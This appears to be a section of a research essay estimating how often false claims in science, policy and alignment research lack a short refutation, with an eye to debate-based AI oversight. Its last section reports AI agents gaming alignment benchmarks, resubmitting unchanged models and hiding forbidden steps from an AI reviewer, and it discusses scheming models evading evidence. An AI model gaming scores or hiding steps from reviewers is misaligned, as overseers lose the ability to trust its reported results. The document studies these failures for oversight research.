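Suppose an adviser tells a hospital that a drug prevents nausea after surgery, and cites one trial. The advice depends on the paper's reasoning and arithmetic, the patient records behind it, and other research into the drug. If the paper reports a percentage that its patient numbers can't produce, an opponent can quote both figures. If somebody invented half the patients, the evidence may be a block of repeated rows in a spreadsheet that only the trial's authors hold. If the trial was conducted honestly but its result was a fluke, only other research can show it. The opponent can cite another trial if one exists, but that settles little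 when the literature is as evenly divided as the 99 papers in the earlier example.

### Trials with and without patient data

The best evidence on how often the refutation is in the records is Carlisle's (2020) *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*. Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments at random) submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements.

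He counted data as false if they were copied, impossible or wrongly calculated, whether or not the authors meant to deceive. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that he thought a journal would have retracted it.

| | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

If false data were equally common in trials with and without spreadsheets, about 163 of the 373 trials without them would have contained some, but Carlisle found six. On that assumption, reading the paper alone would identify about 4% of trials with false data, and the evidence for the other 96% is in records that the judge doesn't have.

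Carlisle identified three zombies without spreadsheets, from problems visible in the papers. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 out of 100 patients, and the first number was even every time. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and independent, that would happen about once in four billion trials. In another paper, 21 of the 23 p-values were wrong (a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment had no effect). The third contained data and graphs copied from a published paper.

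The 96% assumes that the two groups were alike, but they were selected differently. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something about a trial looked suspicious, which accounts for 16 of the 153. The journal then began routinely asking for them for trials from the countries that submitted the most papers: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also asked for them whenever it provisionally accepted a trial.

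Carlisle's counts by country allow a fairer comparison, between trials from the same seven countries before and after the change. He found false data in 5 of 171 trials without a spreadsheet before the change (3%) and in 48 of 108 trials with one after it (44%). For China alone, the figures are 0 of 39 and 22 of 48. (The counts by country add up to 75 trials with false data, two more than Carlisle gives in his text, but this makes little difference here.) If the true rate stayed the same, about 7% of the false data was visible from the paper alone, and the rest only in the records.

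The earlier group, however, did not include the most suspicious trials. Carlisle had asked for spreadsheets for 13 other trials from these countries and found false data in seven. The papers for those seven had only raised suspicion, but even if they had been enough to expose the false data, the share visible only in the records would still be about 85%.

Carlisle also knew which country each trial came from, and he spent hours on some spreadsheets. He acknowledges that his categories record his opinion and that he may have been biased against submissions from China and Egypt. A more suspicious reader might have found more problems without the data. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how Alfirevic and colleagues applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in reviews by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence,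 and concluded that 95 (25%) should be excluded. But a checklist can reject a trial without showing that any particular number is false.

False data don't always make a trial's conclusion false. Outside the seven countries, Carlisle found false data in 12 of the 29 trials whose spreadsheets he saw after March 2019, but called only one of them a zombie.

Bramley and colleagues re-examined 209 of the later trials and recorded the problems in each. All 35 trials that Carlisle had marked as fit for retraction came with patient data. In 14 of the 35 (40%), false data was the only problem anyone had identified. The other 21 also had problems such as incorrect results or plagiarism, which an opponent might sometimes have shown without the patient data. So 40% is a cautious minimum for the share of these trials that could be refuted only with the patient data, and it doesn't depend on comparing trials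 that had such data with trials that didn't.

### A long search for a short refutation

The error can be hard to find even with the spreadsheet. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one with 536 rows and 91 columns, from a trial that his journal had already published. He found copied segments after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. A judge could check two identical segments in a minute or two, so the refutation is brief even though finding it took days.

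This kind of search can miss some false data. Carlisle could rarely tell whether an individual value was false, and relied on patterns such as repeated sequences. If somebody invented patients without leaving a pattern, the spreadsheet would contain no evidence of it, and the judge would need the hospital's own records. In another case, three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed. Carlisle noticed only when he compared the three spreadsheets, so a duty to supply the data for one trial might not have exposed the overlap.

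An opponent who argues that a trial's data are false doesn't have to explain how they came to be false. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* points out that published data can reveal errors and impossible values, but that only an investigation can tell fraud from honest mistakes. An opponent may therefore be able to show briefly that the figures are wrong even when fabrication can't be shown briefly. An adviser usually needs to know only whether the figures are wrong.

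### Errors that reviewers could have seen

Reviewers also miss many errors in the paper itself. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. Cochrane later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and similarly concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

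Reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors, but this figure doesn't measure how many lacked a short refutation, because Schroter and colleagues had inserted every error themselves and could have pointed to it. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients favours one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Many reviewers who didn't reject a paper had therefore missed a reason to do so that a debater could have pointed out.

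As in code review, one or two serious flaws may be enough for a rejection, so a reviewer doesn't have to find all nine.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than real ones, so Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 real errors from 83 published papers for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. The papers' own authors had admitted all of these errors. The collection, called SPOT, includes 37 faulty equations or proofs and 27 reused or manipulated images. Son and colleagues removed any error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. They also removed older papers before reporting how many complaints remained, so their counts can't show what proportion of complaints needed outside evidence.

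The best model Son and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so an adviser would have to read about 16 reported problems for each match. Some of the unmatched problems may have been real errors that nobody had listed, although the researchers think this is very unlikely.

Newer systems miss far fewer errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 faulty equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 55.2% of them in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model but splits each paper into parts and devotes more computation to the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

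These results aren't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%. That figure covers all kinds of error, and o3 did much better on equations and proofs, finding 62.6% of those errors when it had four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error, while the original test was stricter.

But the two Gemini results come from the same papers and the same grading method. Gemini missed 13 of the 29 errors (45%) in one reading and three (10%) in the more thorough search. As with the judges in the story debates, the error rate depends heavily on who is checking. Even the three errors missed by the thorough search had a refutation, because somebody had found each one and the paper's authors had agreed it was an error.

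SPOT can't show how many errors in science lack a short refutation, because an error that nobody could pinpoint would never have entered the collection.

A refutation can also be short but too technical for the judge. In a paper on Banach spaces, a kind of abstract mathematical space, the single reading accepted a false claim. The Paper Assistant Tool constructed a counterexample that disproved the main theorem. A mathematician could check the counterexample, but a hospital manager could not in ten minutes, so the debaters would have to break it down further.

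Repairing an error can take much longer than showing it. Jayaram and colleagues let authors use the tool before submitting to two computer science conferences. One author said it had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months, and that fixing it took seven or eight pages of new material. The tool also raised false alarms. Of the authors who answered a survey, only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other called its comments mostly or entirely factual. In a debate, the other side could challenge false alarms, but that would take some of the judge's time.

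Many statistical errors take less expertise to detect. *The present and future of peer review* cites research that found mistakes in 18% of the statistical results reported in psychology journals. An opponent can often show such a mistake by recalculating a p-value from the other numbers in the same sentence.

### Results that need data or a new study

Psychology has recently had a more thorough audit of the data and analysis behind its papers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 attempts to reproduce 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* explains that to *reproduce* a result is to get it again by running the same analysis on the same data. To *replicate* it is to test the same question with new data.

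Teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final datasets, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, largely because the steps between the two were missing. The raw data were fully available for 46.3% of articles. Failing to reproduce a result because data are missing doesn't refute the result.

The teams found coding errors or reporting problems in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but 40.5% of the affected articles had at least one problem that could change the estimates or their interpretation. A debater with the data and code could therefore point to a problem that might matter in about a quarter of all the articles.

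That evidence is harder to get for older papers. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* examined a sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and found available data for 144 (24%). The researchers rebuilt the data for 38 more. Of the 143 papers they then checked, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. An opponent could not have run this check on the 418 papers without data, which made up 70% of the sample. The paper also reports that results reproduced more often in journals that require data sharing.

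Some findings reproduce perfectly but are still wrong because the original sample was unusual. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The new data gave a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of the claims (55.1%). Most of the others showed no clear effect, and 24 showed a significant effect with a different pattern. The median effect was also weaker, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

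The 45% that failed aren't all false. Testing a claim in a different setting can produce a different result, and a true but weak effect can fail to reach significance. The replication researchers used 13 measures of success, with rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Evaluation of replication success* and concluded that one original study and one replication often aren't enough to determine whether the replication succeeded. Combining the two studies with methods that correct for bias in the original gave evidence of an effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases. The remaining 19% to 41% is closer to the share of findings that the new data didn't support, although lack of support doesn't prove that an effect is absent.

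No refutation of these findings existed until somebody ran another study. An opponent can then quote the new result in a sentence, but the judge may still have to decide which study to believe. Competent analysts can disagree even when they use the same data. UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions* reports that 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion.

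### With and without a duty to supply the data

A duty to supply the data works like a burden of proof rule, because an adviser who relies on a study whose authors won't share its data loses the point. Some journals already make similar demands. The *BMJ* now requires data and code for all the research it publishes. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how *Anaesthesia* requested data and code for every trial it sent to reviewers over nine months from June 2023.

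The rule would reject a lot of sound work if applied to older research. If about half of the 70% of papers without data replicate, the same rate as for the others, the rule would exclude roughly a third of all papers even though their findings hold up.

How much the duty helps depends on the question. Estimating the share requires using false claims as proxies for true ones, because nobody can observe what would have refuted a true claim if it had been false. The judge has ten minutes, as in code review, and the debaters do the searching.

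If the question is whether a trial's data are sound enough to use, the share without a short refutation is up to 93% when the judge sees only the paper, based on Carlisle's comparison. For a low estimate, Bramley and colleagues' 40% has to be reduced further. Of the 35 trials fit for retraction, they rated 12 as having a high risk of bias without using the patient data, so an opponent could have attacked those 12 on other grounds. If the same proportion applies to the 14 trials where false data was the only problem, about nine of the 35 remain, or 26%. When the judge also has the data, the share falls close to zero for the kinds of false data that Carlisle could detect, but nobody knows how many careful fabrications he missed.

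The data help less when the question is whether an effect is real and the advice rests on a single study. Suppose the 45% of findings that failed to replicate are false, and about 25% of findings have an error in their data or code that matters, as in the psychology audit. If those errors are equally common in true and false findings, 75% of the false findings have no such error. If the errors occur only in false findings, that share is 20 out of 45, or 44%. If only 19% of findings are false, the lowest figure from López-Nicolás's analysis, the share could be zero, because every false finding could then have such an error.

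Without the data, some of the errors that a debater could have pointed to are no longer visible. Applying the 26% and 93% from the trials to those errors gives the following ranges:

| Question | Judge sees only the paper | Authors must supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data sound? | 26% to 93% | Near 0%, plus careful fabrications |
| Is the effect real? | 59% to 98% | 44% to 75% |

If an adviser faced the two questions equally often, the share would be roughly 40% to 95% without a duty to supply the data, and 20% to 40% with one. These ranges combine figures from anaesthesia trials and social science, and no one has measured how often advisers face each question. The share should be lower where several independent studies already agree, because an opponent can cite them against a false claim.

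## Policy analysis: political fact-checks and disputed statistical findings

Policy analysts rely on scientific studies and on claims about what a law says, how a politician acted or how large a number was. They then have to judge what a policy has caused or would cause. Journalists check many of the simpler factual claims and publish their reasons, so their articles show how people refute false political claims in practice.

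### How fact-checkers refute a claim

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined 100 claims that professional checkers had rated false or mostly false. Half came from PolitiFact, which mainly checks American politicians, and half from Snopes, which checks rumours. The researchers set aside 25 of them, such as misleading photographs and scam websites, because written evidence alone could not settle them. For the other 75, they read the whole article and recorded the main way in which the checkers had refuted the claim:

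| How the checkers refuted the claim | Claims (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 (26.7%) |
| Evidence against the claimant's source or reasoning | 35 (46.7%) |
| The claimant's source was not credible | 14 (18.7%) |
| No trusted evidence supported the claim | 5 (6.7%) |
| Expert statements alone | 1 (1.3%) |

A direct refutation can be very short. For example, someone claimed that Florida governor Ron DeSantis was never asked about coronavirus, but an interview transcript shows that he was.

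The second row includes the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. The claim assumed that the vaccines contain squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Nobody had published evidence that vaccine production would spare sharks, since nobody had a reason to, but the checkers refuted the claim by showing that the vaccines do not contain squalene.

One claim in the third row, that a terrorist in Barcelona was a cousin of Barack Obama, came from a satirical article. Once the judge knows that, the claim has no support left, but it would be hard to find a document stating that the two men are not related.

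To illustrate the last two rows, suppose someone claims that a minister promised a donor a contract at a private dinner. If no record of the dinner turns up, a checker can call the claim unsupported but can't show that it is false. Or suppose the claim is about how a virus spreads, and the checker can only quote virologists who disagree with it. The judge then has to decide whether to trust the virologists.

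### Making the claimant name a source

If claimants don't have to name their source, an opponent can briefly refute only the 20 claims that some evidence directly contradicts. The other 55 (73%) cannot be briefly refuted. If claimants must name their source, the opponent can attack it, and only the six claims in the last two rows (8%) still cannot be briefly refuted. With a sample of 75, the true share could plausibly be from 62% to 82% when claimants don't have to name their source and from 4% to 16% when they do.

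A full burden of proof rule would also settle five of the remaining six claims, leaving one in 75.

This is the clearest evidence that the share depends on the rules of debate. The claims and the checkers' verdicts stay the same, and adding only a requirement to name a source cuts the share to about a ninth. Carlisle's comparison is less clear because the trials with patient data may have differed in other ways from those without it.

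How much the duty helps depends on how precisely the claimant has to identify the source. Another claim in the sample, that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts, was based on a misreading of tax legislation. A judge with ten minutes can't read a long bill to confirm that it contains nothing of the kind. But if the claimant has to quote the passage, the judge can check it almost at once.

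Even after its source is refuted, a claim could still be true for some other reason. Glockner and colleagues point out that the checkers did not prove that no sharks would die. A dishonest debater who lost the point about squalene could offer a second reason, then a third, and the honest debater would have to answer each one. The 8% therefore applies to people limited to the source they actually used, and the share could be higher for a debater who can choose one.

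The 73% may be too low, because it treats every direct refutation as short. Most of the directly refutable claims needed complex reasoning, such as interpreting a law or deriving a statistic. For example, Donald Trump claimed that illegal immigration wasn't on anybody's mind until he raised it when announcing his run for president. To refute this, a checker has to find the date of the announcement and count how often people mentioned the subject before and after it. A debater could present only the totals, but the judge would have to trust them unless the other side disputed a particular count.

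An ordinary web search finds even fewer refutations. Glockner and colleagues also took 100 false claims from a larger dataset that stores Google results for each claim. They chose claims for which their software had found no trace of a published fact-check. The results contained original evidence against only 15 of the claims. They contained evidence in favour of 40, usually because other pages repeated the same misinformation. A judge who counted documents on each side would often accept the false claim.

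### Claims that nobody refuted

These figures leave out false claims that nobody could refute. Fact-checkers usually publish when they have reached a verdict, and Glockner and colleagues sampled only claims with a verdict of false or mostly false. If a checker looked into a false claim, found no evidence against it and dropped it, the claim could not appear in the sample. The SPOT collection of errors in scientific papers had the same gap.

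Some claims that checkers do publish may also be impossible to settle. Glockner and colleagues cite Nieminen and Sankari, who judged 11% of the claims that PolitiFact had checked to be uncheckable. If the same rate applied here, and none of the uncheckable claims were among the six that remain when claimants must name a source, the share would rise from 8% to about 19%. Adding the claims that checkers dropped would raise it further.

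In *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?*, Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2024) searched Google Fact Check, a search engine for published fact-checks, for 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had already reviewed. They got no result for 842 of them. Because all 1,000 claims had been reviewed, this figure doesn't measure how many claims lack a published fact-check. It shows that the search engine often failed to find an existing one. Differently worded versions of the same claim also often produced different results.

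### Claims labelled as lacking evidence

Newer datasets include claims that the available evidence can't settle. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each labelled as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The last label also covers cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added 1,215 more recent claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 1,297 claims that combine text and images.

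| Dataset | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, original claims | 6.2% to 9.2% | 6.3% to 7.6% |
| AVeriTeC, claims added in 2024 | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| AVerImaTeC | 2.3% to 6.0% | 0.7% to 2.0% |

(The ranges cover the separate parts of each dataset that developers use to train and test systems.)

The rate of 6% to 12% for text claims is close to the 8% from Glockner and colleagues' sample and far below the 73%. One likely reason is that AVeriTeC records who made each claim, so labellers could look up the claimant's reasons. The lower rate for claims with images is also plausible, because checkers used reverse image search on between half and two thirds of them, and such a search can produce a short refutation. For example, finding a five-year-old copy of a photograph refutes the claim that it shows yesterday's riot.

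The process used to build AVeriTeC resembles a debate in one respect, because one person judged each claim using only questions and answers written by another. The writer turned each fact-check into an average of 2.6 questions and answered them with evidence that was online before the claim appeared. For about a quarter of the original claims, the two people reached different verdicts on the first attempt, and a new pair tried again. The new pair agreed, so a short set of evidence that two people read the same way existed for these claims, but the first writer hadn't found it.

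If the second pair also disagreed, the researchers discarded the claim. They also discarded opinions, statements about future events, and claims that depended on images. They started with 8,000 articles and had 6,661 left after removing duplicates and pages they couldn't open. If each article had one main claim, they then discarded about 2,100 claims, or 31%, for the reasons above. Counting all of those and the claims labelled as having conflicting or insufficient evidence as impossible to settle would give a share of about 42%. That is certainly too high, because many of the discarded claims just involved a picture.

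These datasets may also make checking look easier than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) criticizes AVeriTeC and similar tests for providing clean and complete evidence. In a debate, the judge instead sees evidence that two opponents have selected.

Automated checkers still make many mistakes on these claims. The best system in the 2024 competition scored 63%. According to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the next year's winner scored 33% on 1,000 new claims, under a revised scoring method. These scores mostly measure how well a system searches, since it has to find suitable evidence as well as reach the right verdict. In a test on 20 claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that their system's Google searches turned up useful evidence for nine. Searches using questions written by people would have found it for 16.

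### What a policy caused

Only about 11% to 12% of the original AVeriTeC claims, and 16% of those added in 2024, are about one thing causing another. Policy analysts probably deal with such claims much more often. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, give the example of the minimum wage, where many studies find that an increase reduces employment and others do not.

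Some of these conflicts arise from different data, so researchers have tested what happens when everyone uses the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, along with immigration figures. Every researcher who finished became a co-author, so nobody needed a striking result to publish.

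The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half could not be distinguished from zero, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 16.9% showed that it increased support. Some teams gave separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in total:

| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The data contradict the hypothesis | 54 | 61% |
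| The data support the hypothesis | 23 | 26% |
| The data cannot test the hypothesis | 12 | 13% |

Two conclusions picked at random would differ 55% of the time. Without the 12 conclusions that the hypothesis was untestable, two would still differ 42% of the time.

Suppose a debater cites one of the 23 supporting analyses for a false claim. The opponent can show that the result disappears when the analysis includes another country or groups the survey answers differently. The debater can reply, often correctly, that the original choice was also reasonable. With 20 choices between two reasonable options, there are more than a million possible analyses, and finding one with a different result does not show which result is right.

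The opponent may not know which choice to attack. Breznau and colleagues identified 107 choices and team characteristics that at least three teams shared. The choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and differences between the researchers explained at most another 1.2%, leaving about 95% unexplained. Teams with more expertise did not agree with each other more closely.

The teams treated disputed choices differently from mistakes. None revised their conclusions after seeing the other teams' results, although they were allowed to. But some results and conclusions did change after the organisers could not reproduce them and told the teams about errors in their code. Pointing out a coding error is a short refutation that the team responsible will usually accept, while a different result from another team is much easier to dismiss.

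Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. The teams had two measures of immigration and six survey questions about different policies, so they were testing several hypotheses and could be expected to get different answers. Most of the estimates lay close to zero, and much of the variation was between analyses by the same team. Engzell adds that survey data of this kind are poorly suited to showing cause and effect.

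In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. If debaters first agree on exactly which measure and policy the claim concerns, some of the disagreement should disappear. But an official who asks whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state has not specified either, and the debaters may then argue about which version of the question to answer.

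Analysts also disagree on subjects other than immigration. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes an experiment in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, and this affected their conclusions. By contrast, most of the reanalyses that UOC reported reached the original conclusion.

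### Rerunning the analysis as a refutation

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, went back to the immigration experiment to ask whether researchers' opinions had influenced their results. They used data on 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had stated their views on immigration policy before starting. Teams in favour of immigration reported that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams against it reported more negative effects. In City Journal, Borjas and Breznau write that a few technical choices were especially important, such as whether to measure the number of immigrants in a country or the rate at which they arrive. The average effect was small, but only teams with strong views used the most extreme combinations of choices.

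If this is right, a dishonest debater could do the same deliberately, by trying many reasonable analyses and presenting the one that gives the desired answer. The adversarial share for causal claims would then be well above the ordinary share. Other participants rated each team's methods without seeing the results, and they gave lower ratings to teams with strong views in either direction. This offers some protection, since a judge might be able to use similar ratings from independent experts.

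Auspurg and Brüderl then disputed Borjas and Breznau's own finding. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, they reproduced the numbers but say that the result depends on a coding error, which effectively excluded 80 data points that contradicted the hypothesis. These came from four teams and made up about 6% of the total. If they are right, a few lines of code and a corrected estimate are enough to refute a claim based on more than a thousand analyses. They could check this because the data are in a public repository, as noted in the supplement to Borjas and Breznau's paper.

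Rerunning an analysis can also refute a claim when nobody has made a mistake. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers run every combination of choices they consider justifiable and report all the results. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which gave one epidemiological question to several analysts, explains how a *specification curve* shows the spread of these results in a single graph. If a debater says that the data clearly show a harmful effect, but only a quarter of the reasonable analyses find one, the opponent can refute the claim with that graph alone.

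This works best against claims that the evidence is strong. It's much weaker against the claim that the effect exists, because the debater can answer that the quarter who found the effect chose the right methods. But under a limit on sensitivity, the debater would probably lose even if the effect were real.

The judge also has to trust the list of analyses. Whoever decides which combinations are reasonable can leave out inconvenient ones or fill the list with near-duplicates that all give the same answer. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 analyses, and 23 choices explained about 16% of the variation, far more than they could explain in the real teams' results. They caution that a simulation starts from one team's way of working and may miss differences that arise between separate teams. A debate over the list could be shorter than one over the original finding, but it could also end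 in the same argument about which methods are sound.

### Forecasts

Claims about what a policy would do are harder still. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded statements about future events because nobody could verify them. If an adviser predicts that a tax cut will create 100,000 jobs next year, no evidence can yet show that the number is wrong. An opponent can sometimes refute the reasoning, for instance by finding an arithmetic mistake or showing that the model used for the prediction failed badly on earlier tax cuts.

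Waiting for the outcome doesn't always settle whether a forecast was right. If employment falls, the adviser can say that it would have fallen further without the tax cut, which turns the forecast into a disputed causal claim. If the government never passes the tax cut, nobody will observe what it would have done. A forecast of a 70% chance is compatible with either outcome, so only a long record of such forecasts can show that the forecaster's probabilities are unreliable. A burden of proof rule does little to help, because the adviser can easily produce a model to support the tax cut forecast.

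### An estimate for policy analysis

As with scientific advice, the estimate uses known false claims as a stand-in for all claims and assumes the judge has ten minutes. About 73% of simple factual claims have no short refutation if claimants don't have to name their sources, compared with between 8% and 19% if they do. The 19% figure includes the uncheckable claims.

The experiments with many analysts each measure disagreement about only one question or a handful, so they can't show what share of causal claims provoke such disagreement. A reasonable lower limit comes from the estimates for whether a scientific effect is real, which started at 44% when authors had to supply their data and 59% when they didn't. The upper limit is 100%, which would apply if every disputed effect and forecast came down to a choice between defensible methods. Policy questions are probably in the upper part of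 this range, since governments can rarely repeat a policy to see whether it has the same effect.

The overall share then depends on how many of an analyst's questions are about causes or forecasts:

| Questions about causes or forecasts | Claimants need not supply sources or data | Claimants must supply them |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 70% to 80% | 17% to 39% |
| Three quarters | 63% to 93% | 35% to 80% |

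That gives a range of roughly 60% to 95% without a duty to supply sources and data, and 15% to 80% with one. The second range is probably closer to professional policy analysis, where analysts normally cite their sources but don't always share their data. The figures for factual claims are less certain than they look, because they come partly from internet rumours that analysts wouldn't spend time on. An analyst's factual claims may be easier to refute if they rely on official statistics, or harder if the relevant documents are confidential.

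## Alignment research and the argument that the hardest questions are worst affected

Like policy analysts forecasting what a law will do, alignment researchers often have to forecast how an AI system will behave before anyone has built it, or when trying it out would be too dangerous. They also make claims that are as easy to check as a failing test. Some researchers want AI systems to take over much of this work, with people supervising them through methods such as debate, so it matters how much of the work is of each kind.

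### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest. Its paper might make three kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | The model's score on an honesty test rose from 60% to 80% | A rerun with a different score, or a log showing test questions in the training data |
| Interpretation of an experiment | The model has become more honest | Often a new experiment, such as one where the model lies because it doesn't recognise the test |
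| Conceptual claim about future systems | This training will keep far more capable models honest | Often nothing yet, unless the reasoning contradicts itself |

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, sort research tasks in a similar way. They call a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts reliably agree, as with writing the code for an experiment. *Fuzzy* tasks have no clear criteria, though some are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Some of these tasks depend on claims that cannot be briefly refuted, but people can also be systematically wrong about a claim that a single piece of evidence would refute.

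Some researchers expect alignment research to involve more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI systems more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and try again. An alignment researcher can't safely test a powerful model in a situation where it could do serious harm. She has to test something else, such as the model's honesty in a simulated office, and then judge how much the result reveals about the dangerous situation.

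Correct results can also lead to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%.

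An opponent who knew about the shared theory could refute the 0.1% figure in a sentence. Finding such a link may be much harder, because papers can depend on each other in ways that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and 30 papers form over a billion such groups.

### Alignment problems that come with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some alignment questions are easy to check. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. For each problem, the agents proposed training methods, spent about 30 minutes training a small language model with each one, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.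 On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that was hidden from the agents.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could keep revising their methods and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted each idea once.

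False claims about scores like these usually have a short refutation. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping chance would raise its score, which a judge could see from the two identical submissions. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format. In eight, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI reviewer, which a judge could check by comparing the agent's description with its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. An automated monitor had to read every transcript to find the cheating, and nobody knows how much it missed.

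The same study also makes claims that are harder to refute. A higher score doesn't establish that a model will behave better in use. In a variation on the sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks but worse on a second test, an audit in which the model held longer conversations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even the audit only approximates real use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their conclusion that automated alignment training could become practical in the near term is a forecast.

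Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems because public benchmarks already measure them. They contrast these problems with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, which no such benchmark can settle. Their study therefore shows that claims in part of alignment research can be briefly refuted, but it can't show how large that part is.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

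*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on questions without a score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each paper's main research question and write its own paper. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and on a scale from 1 to 6 gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

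The lower-scoring paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The agent was asked to design a detector that warns when such a model has become less accurate on new data. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none gave an advantage, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

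A single working signal would refute the agent's conclusion, but the review contains no example of one. Nguyen wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tested do fail. He objects that six failures don't support a claim about every possible signal, and a judge can see that by comparing the conclusion with the list of experiments. Like a burden of proof rule, his objection defeats the claim without showing that it is false.

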